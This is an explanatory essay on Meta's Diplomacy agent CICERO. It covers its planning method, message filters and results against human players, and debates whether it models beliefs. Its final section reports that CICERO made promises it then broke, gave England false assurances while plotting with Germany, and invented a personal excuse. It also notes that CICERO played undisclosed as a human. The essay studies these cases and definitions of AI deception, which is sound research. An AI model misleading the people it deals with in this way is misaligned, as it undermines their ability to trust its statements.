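*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL and tested it on no-press Diplomacy, using 226 human games that the models had not seen. Pure imitation predicted people's orders well but played weakly, and planning without an anchor had the opposite result. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people about as well as imitation did and scored about 1.4 times as high against copies of the imitation policy. The value term therefore made the agent stronger at Diplomacy but not clearly better at predicting people, whereas a related method improved both in chess and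 Go.

CICERO uses a variant with several values of λ. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* presents these values as different types of player, much like Harsanyi's types. A player with a high λ does what people usually do after such a conversation, and a player with a low λ does whatever gains the most. CICERO gives equal probability to six values between 0.001 and 0.3. In the example above, averaging the replies over all six would give an English attack a probability of about 0.70. CICERO raises the values when the outcome of the game is very uncertain, based on an informal observation that people then respond less to small differences in value. On the first turn it multiplies them by ten, so that it expects and plays the variety of openings that people use.

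The values come from a network that was trained by self-play and does not take messages as input. A version of the same penalty kept the self-play close to human habits. Human games alone would have provided only about 100,000 final results, which is not many for learning the value of a mid-game position. In simulated games against six copies of an agent that only imitated people, CICERO averaged 32.0% of the score, compared with 25.8% when its value network was trained only on human games.

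### Planning around private conversations

Diplomacy players talk in private, so CICERO has to track who could have seen which messages. Suppose CICERO plays Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria. France did not see the messages and cannot respond to them. But if CICERO ran piKL for all seven players together, its prediction for France would adjust to the secret plan.

CICERO therefore runs piKL separately with each of the other six players. In the run with France, only CICERO and France choose their orders with piKL, and the anchor policies for both depend only on the board, recent orders and the messages between those two. A faster model that does not read messages supplies orders for the other five players. Each run takes 256 rounds and considers up to 35 sets of orders per player. Meta describes the planner as predicting, among other things, "what moves the players think CICERO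 will make", although it is debatable whether the calculation represents anyone's beliefs.

Separate predictions miss coordination between two other players. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich, and CICERO cannot tell which. If it gives each player's two options a probability of 0.5 and treats the players' choices as independent, the German support will match the French move in only half of its predictions. But people who cooperate usually write matching orders, and the model that does not read messages has learned this from their games.

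CICERO uses this model to correct the separate predictions. It draws 1,000 combinations of orders from them and weights each one by the model's probability for the whole combination, divided by the probability it would have if the players chose independently. If the model gives 0.45 to each of the two matching pairs and 0.05 to each of the two mismatched ones, the weights are 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. These weights raise the share of matching pairs from 50% to 90%. CICERO still can't predict where the French army will go, but it can predict that the army will probably have German support.

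### Choosing orders and proposals

For its own orders, CICERO picks the set a with the highest value of

uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + λ ln τᵢ(a)

where π₋ᵢ is now the combined prediction for the other players and λ is only 0.003. The anchor policy therefore has very little influence. If the conversation makes one set of orders four times as likely as another, CICERO will still choose the less likely set if it is worth at least about 0.004 more. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a small λ so that CICERO could do something better than what a person in its place would most likely do. It also means that CICERO generally expects other players to follow their conversations more closely than it follows its own.

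These orders become CICERO's half of the intent. The other half is a set of orders for the recipient, and CICERO can propose something that the recipient was not already planning. It considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option, both in the planner's estimate of what the recipient will play and in a conversation model's estimate of what people would discuss at that point. From these, CICERO picks the set that is best for itself.

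For example, suppose CICERO plays France and is writing to Germany. The planner assigns a probability of 0.50 that Germany holds its position, 0.30 that it supports a French attack on Belgium, and 0.02 that it abandons Munich. France would gain most if Germany abandoned Munich, but CICERO won't ask for this because the probability is below the cutoff of 0.05. If people might plausibly discuss both of the other options, CICERO will ask for support into Belgium, which is better for France than a German hold. This keeps CICERO from making absurd requests while still steering the conversation toward its own interests. An intent can also include orders for the following turn, but the model of human conversation generates these without any planning.

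To show how the planner responds to messages, Bakhtin and colleagues use a position in which CICERO, playing France, is at war with England. Both would be better off fighting someone else, and CICERO has just written, "Do you want to call this fight off?" They tried three replies from England.

In one reply, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. CICERO, playing France, now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. CICERO pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

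In another scenario, England says that France has been fighting it all game and that it cannot trust France. CICERO puts the chance that England will attack at about 90%. It sends its fleet to attack Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.

England can also try to exploit the offer by agreeing to leave the Channel only if France moves its armies from Kiel and Holland to Munich and Belgium. CICERO, playing France, withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving Kiel and Holland would make it too vulnerable. An agent that only imitated people might have accepted the whole proposal.

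### Filtering the messages

The dialogue model makes mistakes even when the plan is good. It can discuss moves that never happened, contradict an earlier message or miscount armies, and CICERO can lose an ally over one such message. CICERO therefore runs the messages it writes through several filters and sends only some of them.

CICERO uses sixteen classifiers to filter out nonsensical messages. The researchers trained them to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, made for instance by changing "Paris" to "Picardy", or by deleting half the words and having a weak language model fill the gaps. CICERO rejects a message if any classifier gives a high enough probability that it is corrupted. In a test with 362 messages rated by experts, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. In the games against people, the filter rejected 53% of the messages it checked. It shortened the typical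 message by only about 7% in tests, although a filter this strict could favor bland messages such as "ok", which are hard to get wrong.

Another filter checks that a message matches CICERO's intent. It uses a model that predicts orders from dialogue, and blocks the message if sending it would noticeably lower the probability the model assigns to CICERO's planned orders. Brown and colleagues tested this filter on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the intent. It caught 13 of those (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 for each contradictory message it caught. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed the rejected messages found that most did not clearly contradict the plan, but that many were poor or generic anyway.

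A third check estimates how a message would affect CICERO's prospects. If CICERO plans to attack England, for example, it should not tell England. For each of eight candidate messages, the planner predicts the recipient's orders as if CICERO had sent it, then calculates how well CICERO's planned orders would do against them. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discards the worst three and picks one of the rest at random. When experts compared a message that passed this filter with one that failed and had a preference, they preferred the passing message 62% of the time. That is better than chance but far from reliable, which makes the filter more useful for avoiding blunders than for finding the most persuasive message. The researchers used it only to avoid blunders.

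When CICERO plans to attack the player it is writing to, the value filter would reject a frank warning, and the intent filter would tend to reject a false reassurance. A message about something else could pass both filters.

Other filters remove insults, repeated messages and references to things the model cannot know about, such as a player's time zone.

CICERO also uses a model trained on human habits to decide whether to write at all, but most people write too little. The best 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers therefore added rules that made CICERO try to write to everyone on each turn of the first two years, and after that to any player it planned to cooperate with. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it still sometimes stopped replying to an ally who had rejected its plan and suggested a worse one.

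### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, and no game went past the game year 1908. CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, so the researchers ran its conversation with each player on a separate machine. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game.

The league scores each player by the square of the number of supply centers they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. If two players are eliminated and the other five finish with 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centers, the squares add up to 300 and the leader gets 144/300, or 48%. The player with 6 centers gets 12%, so the system strongly rewards being ahead.

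CICERO averaged 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so if one player averages 25.8%, the other six must average about 12.4%. CICERO's rankings are more informative than its opponents' average. It placed fourth among the 46 players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

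Nobody told the players that CICERO was in their games, although the website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game allowed AI players. Brown and colleagues say they did not disclose CICERO's presence because they wanted to see whether it could pass as a person and expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players had said they tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. The researchers told all the players about CICERO afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

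No player suggested in messages during the games that they thought they were playing an AI, although one mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game. The short turns probably helped CICERO avoid detection, and longer negotiations would be a harder test. CICERO still sent some messages that contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board, but the researchers suspect that players blamed these on haste because humans make similar mistakes.

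The league results cannot show how much each part of CICERO contributed, because it always played with all of them. However, one comparison suggests that its conversations helped it coordinate. The researchers counted how often one player's unit supported another player's move and that move actually took place. CICERO took part in 2.6 such moves per game, compared with the 2.1 it would have had using the orders it was planning before each round of talk. Human players took part in 3.5.

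Simulated games gave less support to the intents and filters. Against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32.0%, while a version without intents or filters scored 35.5% and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. Brown and colleagues explain that people in the training games sent many friendly messages to players they were cooperating with. The imitation agents had learned this pattern, so any agent that sent many messages could get them to cooperate, whatever it wrote. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, very close to an equal one-seventh share. The evidence that intents improve CICERO's messages therefore comes from the expert ratings, not its scores.

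### Later agents

Some later work has replaced CICERO's specialized planner with a general language model. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to play no-press Diplomacy. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. The researchers used piKL to calculate what different orders were worth in games played by an older agent, and trained the model to favor the better ones. In games among a pool of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% of the score and CICERO 20.8%, with neither planning ahead during play. Against six copies of the older agent, the trained model scored 29.4% when it chose orders one unit at a time and 0.8% when it did not. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training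 data as CICERO, though they inferred CICERO's figure from the computing power it used. The comparison covers only tactics, because DipLLM does not send messages. For full-press games, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models by reinforcement learning, using the software of Duffy and colleagues. The training rewards models for doing better than their own average over a group of games with the same starting conditions.

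## Whether CICERO models beliefs or only actions

For each of the other players, CICERO's planner calculates a policy, which is a probability for every set of orders that the player might write. In their abstract, however, Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO works by "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". Meta uses both kinds of description on its project page, crediting CICERO with modeling other players' "likely moves" and with "the ability to understand what other players are trying to achieve".

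Some of the confusion comes from the word "belief", which the researchers mostly use for CICERO's own estimates. In the supplement, they use "belief distribution over actions" to mean how likely CICERO's planner considers each set of orders another player might give. To infer the players' beliefs, CICERO would need to estimate, for example, how likely England thinks France is to move into the English Channel.

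### The argument that CICERO has no model of beliefs

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program models beliefs only if it represents what others take to be true separately from the actions that follow.
2. Everything CICERO represents about the other players is a policy or an intent, and both consist of actions.
3. Therefore CICERO does not model beliefs.

The first premise is strict, but without it almost any program that predicts orders from messages would count as modeling beliefs, even one that had only memorized which orders tend to follow which words.

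Several of the researchers' statements support the second premise. CICERO does not explicitly predict whether a message is deceptive, so it has no variable for whether England is lying. Bakhtin and colleagues also write that CICERO reasoned about dialogue "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn", and that it did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over a whole game. Trust is largely a belief about how someone will behave later, and CICERO has no variable for how much England trusts it. A betrayal can still change its predictions, because the network that imitates people takes recent orders and any complaints about them as input.

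The planner's player types, unlike Harsanyi's, do not include what a player believes about the others. CICERO also does not revise the probabilities of these types when a player breaks a promise.

CICERO's use of questions is limited in a similar way. Its language model can write "What's the plan for Bel?" because people write such questions, but its planner cannot estimate the value of the answer. Bakhtin and colleagues report that their intents could not control some uses of dialogue well, including asking questions, strategically revealing information and explaining actions. They considered richer intents, such as ones covering a third player's actions or a message's tone, but these would have been harder to label in the human games and harder for the planner to choose.

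Three days after Meta announced CICERO in 2022, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis gave examples in Communications of the ACM of what human players presumably think, such as that France expects an army in Belgium to move to Holland. They wrote that CICERO succeeds "without directly formulating or representing these kinds of thoughts". They did not argue the point in detail, and the word "directly" means their claim does not rule out that CICERO represents such thoughts in some other form.

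Players in the league could also ignore relationships with little penalty. *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay about the announcement, observes that breakthroughs like this one usually involve finding out why a particular version of a problem is easier than it looks, and it describes CICERO's version as anonymous games with five-minute turns. Players could not see one another's usernames, so nobody could hold an earlier game against CICERO, and they had little time to question its motives.

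### Keeping track of who has seen what

CICERO's defenders can point out that it keeps track of who has seen what, because it makes a separate prediction for each player. Suppose CICERO plays Russia in the game in which France and Germany plot against England. France has told CICERO about the plot, but this does not affect the prediction for England, so CICERO can still expect the English fleet to sail north, which is the right answer to a false-belief test.

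However, CICERO makes the right prediction because it leaves messages out of a calculation, not because it represents England's ignorance. If France now wrote to CICERO, "England has found out," a belief modeler would raise q to nearly 1 and expect England to block the Channel, but CICERO's prediction for England would not change, because the message came from France. Diplomacy players learn much of what they know about each other's beliefs from third parties, and CICERO ignores this information when predicting what the player in question will do.

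The calculation also has no place for q. To work out what England would gain by going north, the planner needs a probability that the French fleet enters the Channel. It uses roughly the probability that the model without access to messages predicts for such a position. This takes no account of France's confession, which CICERO has seen, or of Germany's assurances, which lowered England's own estimate to ⅙ in the earlier example. The second premise therefore holds for beliefs about third players.

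Reading messages seems to help CICERO, though the evidence from simulated games is modest. Against six agents that imitated people, a version of CICERO that sent no messages scored 13.7% when it read the messages it received and 10.8% when its planner ignored them. Each figure has an uncertainty of more than one percentage point. Even a clear gain would show only that messages help predict orders.

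### What a partner expects CICERO to do

A better reply is that, in each round, piKL predicts England's orders by calculating England's response to the policy it currently predicts for CICERO. CICERO chooses its real orders in a later step, so this policy is not what CICERO will actually do. The policy therefore serves as England's expectation about CICERO.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain two of their design choices by what the other players do not know. When CICERO scores a possible message, it does not adapt the recipient's predicted policy to CICERO's real plan, because the recipient does not know the plan. The planner also draws CICERO's type at random, because the other players do not know which type CICERO is.

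Suppose CICERO plays France and plans to enter the Channel. As in the earlier example, going north is worth 4(1 − q) points to England and going to the Channel is worth 3. CICERO considers telling England that its fleet is going to Portugal. People who write this usually do go to Portugal, so the message lowers the probability that the planner gives to a French move into the Channel. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

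| | Without the message | With the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a French move into the Channel, as used in England's reply | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Value to England of going north | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Value to England of going to the Channel | 3 | 3 |
| CICERO's real plan | Enter the Channel | Enter the Channel |

With the message, the planner gives a higher probability to England going north. CICERO's real plan does better against an open coast, so the message gets a higher score. The calculation therefore contains a false belief, the action that follows from it and the profit to CICERO. (The filter that compares messages with CICERO's intent would tend to block this particular message, but that filter works separately.)

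This example undermines the second premise. The number in the first row is a probability of an action, but so is q, which is clearly a belief. The first-row number counts as England's belief because England's reply depends on it and CICERO's own plan can differ from it. A program can therefore represent some of other players' beliefs even if it represents those players only in terms of actions.

A skeptic could answer that the planner assumes this belief rather than inferring it. In the equilibrium piKL looks for, each player's expectations match the policies it predicts for the others. In this model, England can fail to predict CICERO's orders on a given turn, but it cannot be wrong about how CICERO tends to play. The method also assumes that every player knows the anchor policy. If England reads a message in an unusual way, as with the prearranged remark about snow in Moscow, CICERO will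 miss it unless people in the training games reacted similarly to similar messages.

That is a serious limitation, but the expectation may still be a belief. De Weerd and colleagues' simulated negotiators attributed beliefs to their partners even though their assumptions about those partners were often false, such as the assumption that a partner learned at the same speed as they did. CICERO therefore does model one kind of belief, in a highly simplified form, namely what each partner expects CICERO to do this turn. It has no comparable quantity for what a partner believes about other players, past events or later turns.

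The value filter has the same limits. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they designed it so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", but it scores a message only by how the message changes the recipient's orders for the current turn. If CICERO, playing France, told England in 1901 that Italy had cheated France, and England therefore left Liverpool unguarded in 1903, the filter would not count that later effect.

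### Twenty-four games with human players

CICERO's design shows what it could represent, but not how well it influences people, which Wongkamjan and colleagues studied in 24 games. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO played the other powers. Games usually lasted fourteen movement turns of ten minutes each.

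Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew a computer was taking part, and the researchers asked them to guess which players were human. Their accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end.

CICERO won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Its advantage over people varied by power. Playing Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers, compared with 1.0 for people, while for Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Some of these averages come from very few games; people played England only five times, for example.

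The researchers measured lies, broken commitments and persuasion. For lies, they asked people to mark each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. For broken commitments, they trained a program on 8,878 hand-annotated utterances to translate English messages into formal statements about moves. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move but did not order it. For persuasion, they looked for players who adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People entered their plans before each round of talk, and for CICERO the researchers used its recorded intents.

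| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | 7.0% |

People and CICERO each tried to persuade another player in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as CICERO's. People also broke more commitments per message than CICERO did.

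The counts of broken commitments are rough. An expert who checked 4,792 messages agreed with only 20 of the 39 that the program had flagged, and considered eight others to be lies. The program cannot detect a false promise of alliance because it looks only for specific moves. It also counts a promise as broken if the player made it honestly and later changed their mind. The persuasion results are more reliable, since about 81% of the cases the program flagged were correct.

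The human players told CICERO 273 deliberate lies, about 5.3% of their messages to it, and told one another 45, about 2.0% of their messages to people. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from people. These suspicions were unreliable. People marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies.

The players' marks and the experts' judgments did not agree well either. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the senders had marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but only three messages were in both groups. One player promised to keep Burgundy clear, marked the promise as true and then moved in. The mark records what the player thought when sending the message, while the expert could see what happened afterwards.

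Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which only three of the seven copies could communicate. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary English, messages only about game actions, or random messages from old human games. Which power a copy played affected its results far more than communication did, and neither the ordinary English nor the action-only messages clearly improved results over the random ones.

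A follow-up experiment also found that CICERO's moves were more useful than its messages. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an adviser for 41 players in 12 games. On each turn, the system randomly gave a player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% of the moves and 3.4% of the messages. Players gained the most centers when they received both kinds of advice and did worse when they received only messages. The adviser sometimes recommended hostile moves against a power the player wanted to ally with.

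### What the games imply about beliefs

These results make CICERO's victories weak evidence that it models beliefs. If CICERO does about as well with random messages as with real ones, it can win without understanding much about how its messages affect other players. But the games between copies may understate the value of talk, because the recipients were also copies of CICERO, which accepted few suggestions from anyone in its games with people.

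CICERO's weak persuasion doesn't show that it lacks a model of beliefs. The human players knew that a computer was in the game, could often tell which player it was, and lied to it more than to each other. They may have turned down good proposals because a computer made them. CICERO's design also gives it few ways to use what it predicts about a recipient. The value filter only removes the worst few messages, so even a perfect model of the recipient's beliefs would have had a limited effect on what CICERO wrote.

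Another difficulty is that the study measures persuasion by the orders players give. England may believe a warning about France and still send its fleet north because Norway is worth the risk. It may also make a suggested move for its own reasons. In both cases, England's orders are not enough to determine whether CICERO anticipated what England would believe.

### Looking for beliefs inside a network

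The second premise may also be wrong because it covers only the quantities that CICERO's designers defined. The anchor policy comes from a neural network that learned to predict orders from conversations. This network may have learned to represent what players believe because doing so improved its predictions. Researchers have found signs of such representations in other networks.

The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. In one experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers gave false-belief stories to two language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Using probes, they could predict what the main character believed separately from what was true in the story. They then pushed the models' internal activity in the directions the probes had found, a technique called steering. This changed how well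 the models did on theory of mind tasks, including tasks the researchers had not used to train the probe.

The steering result matters because a probe alone can find information that a network never uses. For instance, a probe might detect that a story contains the words "left the room". If changing the network's activity also changes its answers, the network probably uses the information. A later study of more models found that representations of beliefs were more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But representations of other people's beliefs were sensitive to small, irrelevant changes in the prompt, while those of the true situation were fairly stable.

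*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to models that process both images and text. Its probes could decode other agents' beliefs from individual attention heads, the parts of a network that select which pieces of the input to combine. *CoSToM* (2026) uses a different method for conversations, with two copies of the same language model. The first copy processes a dialogue, and the researchers transfer its internal activity at a chosen layer to the second copy, which has to answer questions about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions from that activity alone. Repeating this at different layers shows where the necessary information is. But the second copy is a capable language model and might infer the beliefs itself from a general record of the conversation, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the first copy represented them than a simple probe's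 success would be.

None of this settles what CICERO's network has learned. The network that supplies the anchor policy is based on BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters, far fewer than the 7 billion in the two models above. If representations of beliefs improve with size, CICERO's may be poor, although the network was trained on tens of thousands of Diplomacy conversations.

The case in which Russia thanked England for an agreement that never existed is also evidence against a good internal model of players' beliefs. The network was predicting England's own orders, and England knew it had not agreed to convoy an army to Belgium. A network that tracked what England knew should have discounted the thanks as a mistake or a trick, but this one predicted that the convoy was likely. The full planner avoids this error by considering whether the convoy would benefit England, which doesn't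 require modelling what England remembers. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a weakness, so it does not show how often the network fails in this way.

Meta has released CICERO's code and models, so researchers could test directly whether the network models beliefs. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people marked which of the messages they received they thought were lies. Researchers could use these labels to train a linear probe to predict from the network's activity whether the recipient of a message believed it. They would have to compare messages with similar wording, or the probe might only learn which phrases sound dishonest. If the probe succeeded, they could push the activity toward disbelief and see whether the predicted orders became those of a more suspicious player. If they did, CICERO would have a model of beliefs that its designers did not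 build. If the probe found nothing, the network might still store beliefs in a form too complicated for a linear probe to detect.

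## How CICERO misled players although it was designed to be honest

Meta designed CICERO to base each message on the moves it was planning at the time, so that its promises would be sincere. In 2023, a group of AI safety researchers reviewed records of its games and found that it had promised help to players it then attacked. They called some of this premeditated deception, whereas CICERO's designers had said that it sometimes changed its plans. Which account is right depends on what CICERO was planning when it wrote each message and on what counts as a lie.

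### Lies, broken promises and omissions

Suppose France is writing to England, which has a fleet in the North Sea and wants Belgium.

A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, made to convince the hearer that it is true. France lies if it tells England that Germany has proposed an alliance when Germany has not. An insincere promise is one the speaker does not intend to keep when making it, such as France offering to support the English fleet into Belgium after deciding to attack Belgium with its own units.

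If France means the offer but then needs its army to stop an Italian attack on Marseilles, it breaks a sincere promise. A misleading omission creates or preserves a false impression without a false statement. For instance, England asks France for news, and France talks only about Italy, although it knows that a German fleet is about to enter the North Sea.

Deception means causing someone to believe something false in order to achieve a goal. A lie that nobody believes deceives no one, and players can deceive without words, as when France and Germany stage a fight over Burgundy.

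A sincere promise can also become misleading if a player changes its plan and doesn't say so. Suppose that, with two minutes left to negotiate, France decides to defend Marseilles instead of keeping its promise to England. It could warn England, but it says nothing because it still wants the English fleet to leave the North Sea. France was sincere when it made the promise, but it is now exploiting England's belief in it. This matters for CICERO because it can change its plan many times in a turn.

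### Deception with and without an intention

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs, as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. They chose this definition because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires. It requires only a regular pattern of behavior that creates false beliefs and makes sense as a way to promote another outcome, such as winning a game. They argue that what matters for assessing risk is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

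Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition the same year, in which a deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief that it does not itself hold. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) presents a test of this kind that a computer can run on simple games. A sender S deceives a target T about a statement if all of the following are true:

- S intends to cause T's decision.
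- T believes the statement.
- S does not believe it.
- The statement is false.

The test for intention compares S's behaviour with a reference policy, another way S could have behaved. Roughly, S intends an effect if it departs from the reference policy in order to get that effect. For example, France did not offer support in order to move the English fleet if it would have made the same offer with the fleet certain to leave the North Sea anyway.

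The definitions differ on whether an agent is deceptive if it copies friendly phrases from human games and regularly attacks the players who believe them. Park and colleagues can call it deceptive if the pattern helps it win. Under the intention-based definition, someone would first have to show that the agent used the phrases because of what they made other players do.

Both definitions are hard to apply, because it is difficult to establish an intention from outside and it takes more than a few striking examples to show a pattern. In the journal version of their paper, Park and colleagues concede that "systematic" is subjective, and say they use their definition more as a guide than as a consistent standard.

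Other researchers also define deception without mentioning intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same main title, draws on the study of animal signals and describes AI deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe deception even more broadly, as saying something to alter another's belief. Taken literally, this includes honest warnings, but in practice they looked for mismatches between messages and moves.

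### What the designers did, and what they claimed

The designers removed suspected lies from the training data and based messages on CICERO's real plan. They also made the planner settle on a single set of orders for CICERO instead of a range of possibilities. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), this avoids inconsistency between CICERO's messages and its actions.

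According to Bakhtin and colleagues, basing messages on the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty" and helps it coordinate, but can also give an enemy useful information. To limit that risk, they use the value filter to discard some of the messages that would hurt CICERO's prospects. In the supplement, they compare this to Rock, Paper, Scissors, where a player who intends to play Rock should not announce it.

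When CICERO plans an attack, the filter for contradictions favors messages that make the victim expect CICERO's real move. This conflicts with the value filter, which favors messages that leave the victim unprepared.

The protection against false promises also covered very little of what players talk about. The contradiction filter checked only whether a message made CICERO's own orders for the current turn look less likely, so it did not check promises about next year, claims about what a third player said, or statements about life outside the game.

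CICERO's designers made claims of varying strength about its honesty. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further on Twitter, writing that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". He added that it sometimes changes its mind, according to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Meta also promoted a video that attributed CICERO's strength as a player to "its use of honesty".

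Park and colleagues quote Lewis as claiming that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" by attacking its allies. Their quotation leaves out his words "designed to" and his remark about CICERO changing its mind. Lewis was describing how CICERO chose its messages, and he did not promise that it would stay loyal. But his claim about "all its messages" was too strong even according to his own team's paper.

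### The documented cases

Park and colleagues examined Meta's game transcripts and public sources, and give these examples:

| CICERO's power and the other player | What CICERO told the player | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France, to England | It would support an English move from the North Sea to Belgium | It had agreed with Germany to attack England, and attacked Belgium that turn |
| France, to England | It agreed to keep an area free of both sides' units | It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England |
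| Austria, to Russia | It agreed not to attack | It attacked Russia |
| France, to a player who asked where it had been | "I am on the phone with my gf" | Its computers had been down for ten minutes |

The first row follows the 2024 version in *Patterns*. In the 2023 preprint, Park and colleagues instead describe the promise as an offer to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. The case is stronger in the later account, because an attack on Belgium plainly contradicts an offer to support an English move there.

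### The promise to England

CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a "Sealion" alliance against England and asked which of them should advance into the North Sea. It then told England that it would support a move from the North Sea to Belgium. Finally it told Germany to move into the North Sea, adding, "England thinks I'm supporting him". CICERO finished that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

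This was at least a broken promise. Park and colleagues argue that it was also insincere, because CICERO had already planned with Germany to betray England when it made the agreement. For a human player, this would be very strong evidence of insincerity, because people usually remember a plan to betray someone while they are talking to that person.

CICERO's plans are less stable. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* describes plans that CICERO "develops and revises over time". A new plan need not resemble the previous one. CICERO may therefore have planned to attack England while talking to Germany, planned to support England while talking to England, and then returned to its plan to attack.

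According to the paper's supplement, before CICERO plans a message, it draws a set of orders for itself and the recipient from a model of what people would discuss at that point in their conversation. It then adds those orders to the options it considers. If CICERO is playing France, a friendly exchange with England might add a plan to support an English move into Belgium, while a conversation with Germany about attacking England might add a plan to attack England. If the two plans were worth almost the same to CICERO, its choice between them could depend on whom it was writing to.

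*We need to talk about Cicero* rejects this explanation as absurd. The post compares CICERO to someone who lets a friend believe they will share an apartment after signing for a different one. It judges CICERO by whether its messages and actions together look strategically deceptive and harm another player. That standard is reasonable for judging the harm to England, but it does not tell an engineer what to fix. Unstable plans would call for a way to make CICERO stick to its commitments, while messages that contradicted its plans would call for a better filter.

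The other main possibility is that CICERO planned the attack throughout, but its dialogue model wrote a message offering support anyway. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile plans sometimes gave the dialogue model unfamiliar inputs, because people rarely state their intentions honestly to an enemy. When a person in the training games planned an attack but promised support, the labeling method was meant to label the message with the promised support rather than the attack. The model therefore had few training examples of what an honest player writes to someone they are about to attack. Some deceptive messages were probably still labeled with the attack, which would have trained the model to reassure victims.

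The contradiction filter should have stopped such messages, but it missed some. In a test on 1,013 messages, it would have passed seven of the 20 that contradicted the plan and about 755 others, so 0.9% of the messages that passed were contradictory. At that rate, the 5,277 messages CICERO sent in its league games would include nearly 50 contradictions, or a little over one per game. The test used an early version of CICERO and very few contradictions, so the real number could have been quite different. The filter may also have been better at catching blatant contradictions, such as a promise of support from a player planning an attack, than average ones.

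The planner could also have contributed in a less obvious way, because CICERO proposes whichever plausible English orders are best for itself. If Germany is about to enter the North Sea, the best English order for CICERO may be one that moves the English fleet out, such as a move to Belgium. The dialogue model then has to write a message that fits that move, and in human games an offer of support is a natural way to suggest one. In that case, the planner would have chosen the move because it helped CICERO, and the dialogue model would have added the false promise of support that made it attractive to England.

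This last possibility is difficult for the intention-based definition. CICERO would have aimed to cause England's decision, as the test requires, but its planner would have neither represented the promise of support nor chosen it because it was false. A person who wants a result usually also intends the steps they take to reach it, but in CICERO the goal and the false statement would have come from separate programs.

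In its final message to Germany, CICERO urged Germany to attack and described England's belief as mistaken, so by then its plan had probably turned against England, whatever it had been earlier. If so, CICERO left a promise uncorrected that it no longer planned to keep, which is at least a misleading omission in addition to a broken promise.

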